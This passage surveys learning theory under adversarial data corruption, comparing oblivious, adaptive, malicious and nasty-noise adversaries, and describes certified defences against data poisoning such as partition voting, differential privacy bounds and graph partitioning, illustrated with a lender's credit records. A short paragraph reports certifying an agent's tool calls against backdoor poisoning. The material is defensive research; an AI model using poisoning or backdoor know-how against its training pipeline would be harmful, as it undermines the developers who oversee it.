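This is the subsampling method of Blanc and Valiant, who prove that it works in general. Let A be any learner that uses n examples, and A′ the same learner run on a random n out of N. Consider any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether the rule's error exceeds 10%. The highest probability of a "yes" that an oblivious adversary can achieve against A differs by at most τ from the highest that the corresponding adaptive adversary can achieve against A′, provided that N is on the order of

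n⁴ (ln K)² / τ⁴.

Here K is the number of values a single example can take after corruption. K is 2 for deletions, since a record is either kept or deleted, and for flips of a binary label. For arbitrary replacements, K is the number of possible examples.

The proof has to handle adaptive strategies that no single oblivious strategy can imitate. Suppose the examples are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary can change every copy of the rarer symbol into the more common one, so that the sample is all zeros or all ones, each with probability 1/2. A random pair from this sample is then 00 or 11. Independent draws from one fixed distribution cannot produce both pairs without sometimes producing 01.

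An oblivious adversary can match this by tossing a coin and committing to all zeros or all ones. Both distributions are within total variation distance 1/2 of the fair coin. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, a random mixture of oblivious strategies can imitate any adaptive one to within τ. At least one strategy in the mixture does as much damage as the mixture does on average, so the oblivious adversary can use that one without randomizing.

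The theorem requires a great deal of data. For n = 74, the n⁴ factor alone is about 30 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks are possible than for planning data collection. The running time remains polynomial if A runs in polynomial time.

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable when the adversary is adaptive rather than oblivious. Suppose the examples are uniform draws from an unknown subset of the numbers 1 to M, and the task is to estimate the size of the subset to within a constant factor. The learner needs about √M examples, up to logarithmic factors, against an oblivious subtractive adversary, but about M against an adaptive one. With only √M examples, the main clue to the subset's size is how often numbers repeat, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the few repeats. For M = 1,000,000, the learner needs roughly a thousand examples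 against the oblivious adversary and roughly a million against the adaptive one.

The factor ln K also matters because it is unbounded when the set of possible examples is infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, found a task in which an adaptive adversary gains an advantage that no amount of data removes. The learner must estimate the distribution itself, to within a constant multiple of η, from examples with an unbounded range of values. They took a class of distributions from earlier work, which is learnable when an oblivious adversary adds examples, and constructed an adaptive adversary who makes every learner fail by adding examples.

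Their additive adversary runs a subtractive one in reverse. It takes a sample from one distribution and adds the points that a subtractive adversary would have deleted from a sample of another, so the learner cannot tell which distribution the original sample came from. Lechner and colleagues describe the class as somewhat contrived. The gap between adaptive and oblivious adversaries can be small in simpler problems. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that deciding which of two known distributions produced the data takes comparable sample sizes against either adversary, after a slight adjustment of η.

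### Malicious against nasty noise

Malicious noise lies between the oblivious and adaptive additive models, since the adversary knows only the earlier examples. Blanc and Valiant show that all three models are equivalent up to a polynomial increase in sample size. Their result does not make nasty noise equivalent to these models, because a nasty adversary can delete clean examples as well as add false ones.

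With unlimited computing time, the difference between the two kinds of noise hardly matters, because ERM can search the whole class and keep its error within a small multiple of η under both. Blanc and colleagues therefore ask whether it matters for efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. They find that the answer depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs or only for a single known distribution.

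For learners that must cope with every distribution, as PAC learning requires, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equally hard. If an efficient learner achieves error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then another efficient learner achieves error of about

ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. With η = 5% and ε = 6%, the error under nasty noise is about 10.7%.

The formula follows from an argument about TV noise. An adversary who shifts the distribution of labelled examples by η removes a share η of it and adds an equal share of something else. The examples that remain after the removal are still correctly labelled, but their inputs are distributed differently. For example, if the adversary removes borrowers in the strip, the rest look like an uncorrupted sample from a population in which few people have those incomes.

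A learner that tolerates malicious noise for every population can handle the added examples and also works for the population that remains after the removals. Its error is therefore at most ε on the remaining share 1 − η. It may be wrong on all of the removed share η, so its total error is at most ε(1 − η) + η. Subsampling then extends the guarantee from TV noise to nasty noise. Blanc proves that no conversion from malicious to nasty noise can guarantee a smaller increase in error.

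The usual way to make a learner more reliable is to split the data into pieces, train on each piece and choose the rule that performs best on a held-out piece. This method assumes that the pieces are independent, but a nasty adversary sees all the data and can coordinate its corruption across them. Blanc and colleagues show that the method fails under nasty noise and give a replacement. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the replacement needs only a factor of log(1/δ) more data, apart from a dependence on accuracy.

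Kearns and Li showed that any efficient learner that needs n clean examples can be converted into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate on the order of (log n)/n. The equivalence between malicious and nasty noise extends this result to nasty noise. Without the conversion, the learner is safe only at rates well below 1/n, where a sample of n examples probably contains no corruption.

### What a contradictory pair gives away

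A learner may instead know the distribution of inputs, for example that every combination of features is equally likely. The argument about removed examples then fails, because the remaining inputs no longer follow the distribution for which the learner was designed. Blanc and colleagues prove that for every constant r, however large, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but for which no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

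The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The gap comes from contradictory pairs of examples. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the clean sample contains (x, +1). A malicious adversary cannot choose to remove this example, but it can use one of its own to add (x, −1). Since c gives x only one label, it can be inferred that one of the two examples is false, but not which one, so the adversary has in effect erased the label. A nasty adversary can replace (x, +1) with (x, −1), which flips the label and leaves no sign of tampering.

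Blanc and colleagues use this difference to construct a learning problem. Each rule in their class has a secret key. On one part of the inputs, the labels form a codeword from which an efficient learner can recover the key, and each bit of the codeword appears at many inputs. On the other part, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose values no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips without the key.

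The codewords consist mostly of a single symbol. With a small budget, a nasty adversary can flip the few exceptions, making every codeword look the same, so the learner cannot recover the key. Even with a much larger budget, a malicious adversary can only erase bits. The learner can then list the few codewords that fit the remaining bits, compute the keys they allow, and check each key against the labels on the other part.

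To do this, the learner has to treat a contradictory pair as evidence of tampering, which many learners don't do. Blanc and colleagues call a learner ICE, for "ignores contradictory examples", if adding both (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the sample never changes its output. Learners that use the data only through averages of g(x)·y have this property, because the contributions of the two examples cancel. So does ERM if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, since the pair adds exactly one error to every hypothesis in the class.

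For an ICE learner, adding a false example can have the same effect as deleting a genuine one. In the lender's ten records, one invented defaulter with income 60 cancels the genuine borrower at the same income who repaid. Every cut-off between 50 and 70 then makes one error, so they tie, as they would if the genuine record were deleted. Adding a second such defaulter has the same effect as flipping the genuine record's label.

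A malicious adversary can therefore imitate any nasty replacement with two examples, one to cancel the genuine example and one to insert the false one. So an efficient ICE learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error, even when the distribution of inputs is fixed. The factor of two matches the symmetric difference, which also counts a replacement as two edits.

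Blanc and colleagues also prove, again assuming one-way functions exist, that no conversion can guarantee a constant fraction of η larger than one half. They built the class with the unbounded gap specifically for the proof, and it is an open question whether paying attention to contradictions helps a learner on any natural class.

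## The lowest error a learner can guarantee at a given corruption rate

When an adversary controls a fixed share of the data, the lender cannot avoid some error, however many records it collects. Suppose 20% of applicants report an income of exactly 60. The true cut-off could be 55, in which case these applicants repay, or 65, in which case they default. Both cut-offs give the same prediction for everyone else.

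The adversary may corrupt η = 10% of the records. It flips the label of each record at 60 with probability 50%. Each record has a 20% chance of being at 60, so each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The flips are independent, so their number follows the binomial distribution that nasty noise requires.

Under either truth, half of the records at 60 now show repayment and half show default. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more would not help. A deterministic hypothesis must predict the same outcome for everyone at 60, so under one of the two truths it is wrong about all of them. Its error is then 20%, or 2η. Choosing between the two cut-offs at random during training doesn't avoid this, because under at least one truth the chosen rule still has an error of 2η at least half of the time.

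Bshouty and colleagues proved this bound in their work on nasty noise. It holds for any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, because a PAC guarantee must cover every distribution, including one that gives the second input a probability of 2η. The adversary in the proof only flips labels, so the bound also applies to nasty classification noise.

A malicious adversary cannot choose which clean records to alter, but it can supply records that contradict them. For example, a file of 100 records might have 20 at income 60, ten showing repayment and ten showing default. Under nasty noise, all 20 may be genuine records, ten of them with flipped labels. Under malicious noise, ten are genuine and the adversary supplied the other ten. The file then has 90 clean records, so people at income 60 make up 10/90, or 11.1%, of applicants. In general, at corruption rate η,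 the genuine and contradictory labels balance when the input they share has probability η/(1 − η), which is also the lowest error that a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee under malicious noise.

Both arguments require the adversary to be able to concentrate its corruption on one input. If the records are picked at random and the adversary can only flip their labels, it can flip only about 10% of the labels at 60, so most labels there remain correct. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that ERM over a finite class can then reach any desired accuracy, with no more examples than are enough under random flips.

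### Why ERM reaches these limits

Suppose the adversary corrupts exactly ηn of the n records, ignoring chance variation in that number. The true rule c makes no errors on the clean dataset S, so it makes at most ηn errors on the corrupted dataset S′. ERM picks the rule h with the fewest errors on S′, so h also makes at most ηn errors there. Restoring the ηn clean records adds at most ηn errors, so h makes at most 2ηn errors on S.

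S is a fair sample from the population, so if n is large enough relative to the VC dimension d, every rule in H has a population error close to its error on S. This has to hold for all rules at once because the adversary influences which one ERM picks. The population error of h is therefore at most 2η plus a small ε.

Under malicious noise, h again makes at most ηn errors on S′. In the worst case, all of them fall on the (1 − η)n clean records, which gives an error of η/(1 − η).

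No deterministic hypothesis can guarantee a lower error than ERM, but other methods can need fewer examples. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, studied malicious noise at a rate that is a small amount Δ below the highest at which a deterministic hypothesis can reach a target error ε. At that rate, ERM needs on the order of dε/Δ² examples. They proved that every learner needs about ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, and that this number is nearly enough for some classes, such as unions of intervals. With d = 10, ε = 10% and Δ = 1%, the formulas give 10,000 examples for ERM and 2,000 for the lower bound, before constants and logarithmic factors.

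### Hypotheses that toss a coin

A deterministic hypothesis must predict the same label for everyone with income 60, even when the evidence is evenly split. A randomised hypothesis chooses each prediction separately at random, with a set probability for each label. If it predicts repayment at income 60 half of the time, it is wrong about half of those people, whether those people repay or not. This lowers the error from 20% to 10% in the nasty example and from 11.1% to 5.6% in the malicious example. The lender could also use the probability itself instead of a random prediction.

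Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that under malicious noise at rate η, even a learner with randomised hypotheses cannot guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η), which is the limit for deterministic hypotheses. For a target error of 10%, the noise rate can be at most 9.1% with a deterministic hypothesis, and the limit with randomisation is 16.7%. But they could approach the randomised limit only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reduced the error to 6/7 of the deterministic limit.

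In April 2026, Blanc closed this gap and found the optimal errors for nasty and label-only noise as well.

| Adversary | Best deterministic error | At η = 0.1 | Best randomised error | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
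| Nasty classification noise (labels only) | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

Blanc also shows that a deterministic hypothesis can come close to the randomised values if no single input is common. The method in effect tosses the coin once for each possible input and keeps the result. Over many distinct inputs, the errors average out. If no input has a probability above p, this adds an error on the order of √(p·ln(1/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For p = one in a million and δ = 5%, that is about 0.2 percentage points, up to a constant factor. A lender that records many features of each applicant would rarely see two identical applicants, so it could use a deterministic rule with little added error.

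### What a nasty adversary gains by removing records

Randomisation halves the error under malicious noise but cuts it by only a quarter under nasty noise when the population is unknown. Blanc's lower bound explains the difference. To adapt it to lending, suppose a lender records each applicant's occupation, there are hundreds of occupations, and any subset of them may be good risks, with the rest bad. Teachers and drivers each make up 10% of applicants, and the other 80% are spread thinly over the remaining occupations.

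With η = 10%, the adversary removes almost all records of drivers and leaves a few with the wrong label. It replaces the removed records with false records of teachers, until the teachers' records are split evenly between the two labels. The learner can then do no better than guess at random for teachers, which adds 5 percentage points to its error. Drivers now look like any other rare occupation with consistent labels. Since most rare occupations have correct labels, the learner should trust them all, which makes it wrong about every driver. This adds another 10 points, for a total error of 15%, or 3η/2.

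A learner given the fact that drivers make up 10% of applicants can infer that their records are missing. It can then toss a coin for drivers too, which lowers the total error to 5% + 5% = 10%, or η.

Blanc's learner for a known population generalises this inference. For each rule c, it estimates how large a fraction of the data the adversary must have corrupted if c were true:

η(c) = max over f of { Pr_S′[c(x) ≠ y or f(x) = 1] − Pr_D[f(x) = 1] }.

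Here f is a test that marks certain inputs. The estimate is large if many labels contradict c, or if marked inputs are more common in the file than in the population. The learner then finds a hypothesis whose error against every rule c is at most about η(c). For the true rule, η(c) is at most slightly above the actual corruption rate, so the hypothesis has an error of at most η + ε. A clean sample of inputs without labels, such as a reliable register of applicants that omits whether they repaid, can replace a full description of the population. The sample must contain on the order of d/ε⁴ inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

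### Finding the hypothesis

The learner for malicious noise doesn't know which records are clean. Blanc therefore requires that, for every rule c in H, the share of records on which c is right and the hypothesis h is wrong be at most half the share on which c is wrong. The true rule is wrong only on corrupted records, which make up at most a share η of all records. Clean records on which h is wrong are therefore at most η/2 of all records, and at most η/(2(1 − η)) of the clean ones.

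In the file of 100, the cut-off 55 is right about the ten people at 60 who repaid and wrong about the ten who defaulted. The cut-off 65 does the reverse. A coin toss is wrong about five of each ten on average.

To turn the condition into a loss function, write the labels as +1 and −1, and let g_h(x) be the average prediction of h at x, so that h predicts +1 with probability (1 + g_h(x))/2. The loss is

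ℓ(c, h) = average over S′ of [c(x)·y·(2 − g_h(x)·y) − g_h(x)·y].

If c is right about a record, the expression in brackets is four times the probability that h is wrong about it. If c is wrong, the expression is −2 whatever h predicts. The loss is therefore at most zero exactly when h meets the condition for c.

One hypothesis must meet the condition for all rules at once. Because the loss is linear in h's average predictions, John von Neumann's minimax theorem reduces this to an easier problem. It is enough to show that, for any way of assigning weights to the rules in H, some hypothesis has a weighted average loss of at most zero. That hypothesis may depend on the weights. Let t be the weighted average of the rules' predictions at x, and let h have the average prediction g(t) there. The requirement holds for both possible labels if

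2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

For example, if rules with 75% of the weight predict repayment, then t = 0.5 and g(t) must be at least 2/3, which means h must predict repayment at least 83% of the time. Drawing one rule at random according to the weights would predict repayment only 75% of the time, so h has to choose the majority's prediction more often than the majority's share of the weight.

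A vote among several randomly drawn rules has this effect. Blanc's hypothesis takes the majority of seven draws with probability 16/19 and uses a single draw otherwise, which gives about 90% in the example. Near t = 0, g must have a slope of exactly 2. A vote of five is too shallow, with a slope of 1.875. A vote of seven has a slope of about 2.19, and sometimes using a single draw lowers this to 2. The VC dimension of seven-way votes is at most a constant multiple of d, so the required sample size stays proportional to d.

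The proof through the minimax theorem does not give a fast way to find the weights. Blanc's algorithm finds them as follows.

1. Give all the weight to an arbitrary rule in H.
2. Form h from the current weights by the voting procedure.
3. Find the rule c with the largest loss against h. If that loss is at most ε, output h.
4. Otherwise, in round r, give c a weight of 2/(r + 2), scale down the other weights to make room, and return to step 2.

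Step 3 is ERM with each record weighted by 2 − g_h(x)·y, so a record that h always gets wrong counts three times as much as one it always gets right. The algorithm can draw a new training set according to these weights and run ordinary ERM on it. About 1/ε rounds are enough, because the updates amount to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method of convex optimisation.

This makes the learner efficient given an ERM oracle, a subroutine that solves ERM for the class. Many classes have no fast subroutine available, and Blanc and colleagues note that the general method, a brute-force search through the class, is typically inefficient.

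The same hypothesis guarantees error at most 3η/2 under nasty noise. The untouched records contribute at most η/2, and the clean records that the adversary replaced add at most η, as in the conversion from malicious to nasty noise.

For label-only noise, Blanc changes the condition. For each rule c, the share of inputs on which the hypothesis disagrees with c must be no larger than the share on which c disagrees with the given labels. This is equivalent to multiaccuracy. Meeting it requires more data and votes among about 1/ε² rules instead of seven.

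| Adversary | Guaranteed error | Labelled examples | Calls to the ERM oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(2(1 − η)) + ε | d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 3η/2 + ε | d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | η + ε | d/ε² | No efficient method known |
| Nasty classification noise | η + ε | d/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |

These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes four times as many examples in the first three rows and sixteen times as many in the last. A learner that accepts a slightly higher multiple of η needs far fewer examples. About d/ε are enough for an error of 0.51·η/(1 − η) + ε under malicious noise, 1.51η + ε under nasty noise with an unknown population, or 1.01η + ε under label-only noise.

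### Limits of the randomised learners

ERM always returns a rule from H, but the optimal randomised learners have to use rules outside it. Suppose the lender has ten equally large branches and knows that exactly one has bad loans. Each rule in H marks one branch as bad. With η = 10%, the adversary relabels the bad branch's loans as good, so the data don't show which branch is bad.

If the learner must choose a rule from H, even at random, some branch has at most a 10% chance of being marked. When that branch is the bad one, the learner has at least a 90% chance of marking the wrong branch, which causes errors on two branches. Its expected error is therefore at least 2η(1 − η), or 18%. Predicting that every branch is good would cause errors on only the bad branch, for an error of 10%. No rule in H makes that prediction, but a majority vote among three rules that mark different branches does.

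The malicious and label-only learners also have to be different. Suppose 15% of the records are at income 60, and two-thirds of those show repayment. Malicious noise at η = 5% could have produced the defaults. In that case people at 60 repay, and a learner must predict repayment for them at least 75% of the time to achieve the optimal error. But label flips at η = 10% could have produced the repayments. People at 60 then default, and a learner can predict repayment at most 67% of the time to achieve it, so no hypothesis can meet both requirements.

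A developer who doesn't know which adversary to expect can use the learner for malicious noise. Its bound of 3η/2 under nasty noise also holds under label-only noise, so its guarantee is better than the best deterministic one in all three noise models.

No one has found an efficient learner that reaches error η under nasty noise with a known population. Blanc's other efficient learners improve on ERM run on the corrupted data, but here the learner must also use the population, and it is unclear what simple method it should improve on. The open problem is to find a learner that is efficient given an ERM oracle. Without the oracle, no efficient learner can work for every class if one-way functions exist, and the class that Blanc and colleagues built to separate malicious from nasty noise is a counterexample.

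### Who bears the error

All these guarantees concern the average error over the population. In the example with occupations, the best learner has an error of 15%. It is wrong about every driver and half of the teachers, and right about nearly everyone else. The average would be the same if the errors were spread evenly over all applicants.

More generally, a learner with an error bound of 15% can still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up at most 15% of applicants, or have an error of 50% on a group that makes up 30%. Randomisation lowers the total error, but it can give different predictions to two teachers with identical records.

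The bounds also depend on how much of the data the adversary corrupts, not on whose records it corrupts. Even if the adversary edits only teachers' records, the guarantee for drivers does not improve.

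## How many edits a single prediction can survive

A bound of 15% on the overall error doesn't help an applicant who falls within the 15%. For a single applicant, a more useful number is how many records someone would have to edit to change the decision. The robustness radius of a prediction is the distance from the dataset to the nearest dataset that changes it. For a learner A and an input x,

r(x) = min { d(S, S′) : A(S′) and A(S) give x different labels }.

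The distance d is the size of the symmetric difference between the datasets if the adversary can insert and delete examples, and the number of flipped labels if the adversary can change only labels.

Two applicants to the same lender can have different radii. On the lender's ten records, ERM sets the cut-off at 55. Flipping the label at income 60 moves the cut-off to 65, which changes the decision on an applicant with income 58, so that decision has a radius of 1. The decision on an applicant with income 100 has a radius of 3. Only a cut-off above 100 would refuse this applicant, and it would predict that all ten borrowers default. After two flips, that cut-off still makes at least three errors, while the cut-off of 55 makes at most two. Flipping the labels at 80, 90 and 100 is enough, because the cut-off above 100 then makes two errors and every other cut-off makes at least three.

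A certificate proves that the prediction is the same for every dataset within some distance ρ, so the radius is at least ρ + 1. An attack that succeeds with k edits proves that the radius is at most k. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, since a better attack may exist.

Developers usually have only the corrupted dataset S′, but a certificate computed from it is still useful. If the certificate covers ρ edits and the adversary made at most ρ, then the clean dataset S is within distance ρ of S′, and training on S would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a learner both classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of edits.

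Retraining on every possible dataset is infeasible except in very small cases. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) count 92 datasets that result from deleting up to two of 13 examples. Deleting up to ten of 1,000 examples gives about 10²³ datasets.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's general defence, avoids this search by limiting how many models a single example can influence.

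1. Choose a number of parts k and a hash function h, which is a fixed rule that turns any example into a whole number. Divide h(z) by k and use the remainder to assign the example z to a part.
2. Train one model on each part, separately from the others.
3. To classify x, count the votes of the k models and predict the label with the most votes. If labels tie, predict the one with the lowest number.

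The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned records to parts in rotation, following their order in the file, inserting one record at the top would move every later record to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c, and n_b the number for another label b. The prediction then survives any

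ρ = ⌊ (n_c − max over b of (n_b + 1[b < c])) / 2 ⌋

insertions and deletions. The term 1[b < c] is 1 if b would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, so it changes at most one model and at most one vote. After ρ edits, c has lost at most ρ votes and b has gained at most ρ, so c's lead over b has shrunk by at most 2ρ. By the definition of ρ, the original lead was at least 2ρ + 1[b < c]. Label c therefore still leads b, or ties with it and wins the tie.

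Suppose the lender trains 50 models, numbers default as 0 and repayment as 1, and gets 31 votes for repayment and 19 for default. Default wins ties, so six changed votes would flip the prediction by producing a 25–25 tie, and ρ = ⌊(31 − 20)/2⌋ = 5. If the counts were reversed, default would still win a 25–25 tie, so ρ = ⌊(31 − 19)/2⌋ = 6.

The certificate assumes that a single edit to any model's part of the training data is enough to change that model's vote, so the true radius can be much larger than the certified one.

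### When the adversary can only flip labels

Levine and Feizi obtain larger certificates for label flips. If the features are trustworthy, every model can use the features of the whole training set, along with the labels from its own part. On images, they first train a network without labels to extract features, then fit the k models on top of it. This would be unsafe against an adversary who could insert images, because one inserted image could change the shared network and therefore every vote.

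The assignment of examples to parts must not depend on their labels. If the hash used the label, flipping it could move an example from one part to another. That would change two models instead of one, halving the number of flips the vote is guaranteed to survive. Levine and Feizi sort the examples by their features and assign them to parts in turn, which also makes the parts equal in size.

The table below shows their 2020 results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. The middle column gives the number of edits at which certified accuracy is 50%.

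| Dataset and adversary | Parts | Edits survived | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| MNIST, label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
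| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

A vote among k models cannot withstand more than k/2 edits, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves less data in each. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on 200 images and is right only about a third of the time, so the certificate is smaller than with 50 parts. Models that defend only against label changes lose less accuracy because they share the same features. The best earlier certificate for label flips covered 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

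The most extreme result comes from telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Levine and Feizi grouped the images into two clusters without using labels, then made each of the 13,007 labels its own part. Each label counts as one vote on which cluster contains the 1s. The classifier is right on 95.5% of test images, and all of those predictions stay correct after 5,952 labels (45.8%) are flipped. This is possible because clustering the images nearly separates the 1s from the 7s, so the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which.

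### Overlapping parts and random samples

Finite Aggregation, the method of Wang and colleagues, reuses examples to get a finer count of the edits a prediction can survive. It splits the data into kd small parts and copies each part into d of kd larger training sets, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data. An edit to one small part can affect d models, but there are d times as many models.

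In Deep Partition Aggregation, an edit can shrink the gap between two labels' vote shares by 2/k. In Finite Aggregation, an edit to part j can shrink it by at most

(1/k) · (1 + share of j's models voting c − share voting b).

The loss equals 2/k only if all d models that use the part vote for c. If half of them vote for c and a quarter already vote for b, the loss is at most 1.25/k. At the same accuracy, Wang and colleagues certified up to 3.05 percentage points more of the MNIST test images and up to 3.87 points more of the CIFAR-10 test images.

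Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, so an edit affects a model only if its sample contains the edited example. Levine and Feizi compare bagging with splitting the data into separate parts, using 60,000 labels, 50 labels per model and 200 flips. A random sample contains a flipped label with probability 15.4%, while with separate parts the flips reach at most 16.7% of the models. Bagging therefore has a slight advantage in principle, but the developer has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models. Wang and colleagues report that separate parts do better in practice. With ten edits to CIFAR-10, separate parts certify over 46% of test images, while bagging certifies under 40% and its certificates also have a 0.1% chance of error.

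All these methods require many models, but the models can be small. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes and made each network narrower as the number of parts grew. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Classifying the 50,000 test images took the 16 networks about six to eight times as long as the single network, depending on the batch size. They also cite the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that partition votes are nearly optimal if the base learner needs as little data as possible.

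*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partitioning to text generation. It certifies an agent's calls to software tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. In tests of practical backdoor attacks, splitting the data and aggregating the models reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A differentially private learner comes with a certificate of a different kind. If δ = 0, one edit changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Making k edits one after another passes through k pairs of neighbouring datasets, so

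Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(S) ∈ E].

Suppose a private learner with ε = 0.1 approves an applicant in 90% of training runs and refuses in 10%, and the lender adopts the more common decision. After 16 edits, the probability of refusal is at most 10% × e^1.6, or 49.5%, so the lender still approves the applicant. After 17 edits, the bound is 54.7%, so refusal could become the more common decision. With ε = 1, the approval is guaranteed to survive only one edit.

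With more than two labels, the edits can lower the probability p₁ of the leading label while raising the probability p₂ of the runner-up. The prediction survives if k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε). For p₁ = 60%, p₂ = 10% and ε = 0.1, this guarantees that it survives up to eight edits.

A positive δ adds at most δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the bound on a probability. With δ = 0.00001 and the 16 edits above, this comes to 0.04 percentage points. A larger difficulty is that the lender has to estimate the 90% by training many times, so the certificate holds with high statistical confidence instead of certainty.

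The factor e^(kε) is often pessimistic, because it assumes every edit has the largest possible effect on the same output. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, analyse all the edits together. They study DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The worst case depends on how many of the R edits are insertions and how many are deletions, so they check all R + 1 combinations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gives higher certified accuracy than an earlier privacy-based analysis. They also found that the earlier analysis left out part of the effect of a larger R.

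A partition vote fits the same framework. If a learner picks one of N models at random, R edits to the data change that model with probability at most R/N, so the learner is private with ε = 0 and δ = R/N for datasets R edits apart. In the lender's vote of 31 to 19, five edits can move each share by at most 10 points. At worst, the majority shrinks from 62% against 38% to 52% against 48%, which gives the same certificate of five edits as before.

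### Bounding the change in the training data

Privacy bounds apply to the output of training. An alternative is to add randomness to the data before training and bound how far the adversary can shift the distribution of the randomized data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, draw random samples of the training set, add noise to the features, and sometimes flip labels at random. They train a model on each sample and combine the models' predictions by vote.

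Their adversary may replace a fixed number of training examples but can't insert or delete any. A budget limits how far each replaced example's features can move, and further budgets cover its label and the test input. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions P and Q as

D_f(P‖Q) = average under Q of f(P/Q),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation is an f-divergence, and so is the quantity that gives the smallest δ for each ε in differential privacy. Rose and Oprea bound the divergence between the clean and corrupted samples, then check whether any shift of that size could reverse the vote.

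Suppose the adversary corrupts 1% of the examples and each model trains on a random sample of 100. About 63% of the samples then contain a corrupted example, and without noise the certificate has to count all those votes as lost. If noise is added and the adversary can move each image by at most one standard deviation of that noise, the formula gives a total variation of about 29%. A label that leads by 80% to 20% would therefore stay ahead, because its share could fall only to 51% while the other label's rose to 49%.

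Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each experiment on MNIST and 1,000 for each on CIFAR-10. In one experiment with 1s and 7s, the adversary could shift training images and the test image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Certified accuracy was over 45% when the adversary corrupted 2% of the training set, while an earlier method that adds noise without drawing samples certified nothing beyond 0.5%. Against an adversary who changes both features and labels, the certificates for this task extended to 3.5% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's figure of 45.8% is for the same task but applies only if the images are unaltered.

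The benefit depends on the adversary's changes being small. On MNIST, when the permitted distance rose from 1 to 2, the certificate became little better than the one from plain bagging. Random label flips helped only in two-class tasks, because with more classes they destroyed too much information.

### Partitioning a graph

Some training data consist of connected items. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and a graph neural network classifies a paper using the papers linked to it. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who flips node labels and inserts or deletes edges. They measure the attack as the number of flipped labels plus the number of edges inserted or deleted, which is the size of the symmetric difference between the original and poisoned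 edge sets.

The voting proof still works when the examples are not independent, because it requires only a rule that assigns each label or edge to a part without depending on the other labels or edges. For this rule, Gosch and colleagues hash the node features, which they assume the adversary cannot alter.

Graphs often have too few labels and edges to divide into many parts. Cora-ML, a graph of 2,810 papers in seven subjects, has 843 training labels in the main experiments. Splitting the labels into 80 parts cuts accuracy from about 79% to nearly 40%. Splitting the edges into more than 50 parts leaves almost no connections in each part. A classifier that ignores edges reaches 74% on the same data, and no edit to the edges can affect it, so an edge certificate is useful only if it guarantees accuracy above 74%.

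Gosch and colleagues generate more training data for each part. To add labels, they spread the known labels to neighbouring papers, train a first model, and adopt its most confident predictions as further labels. To add edges, they connect papers that a first model confidently places in the same subject. They generate each part's additions using only that part's share of the vulnerable data, so one edit still changes at most one vote.

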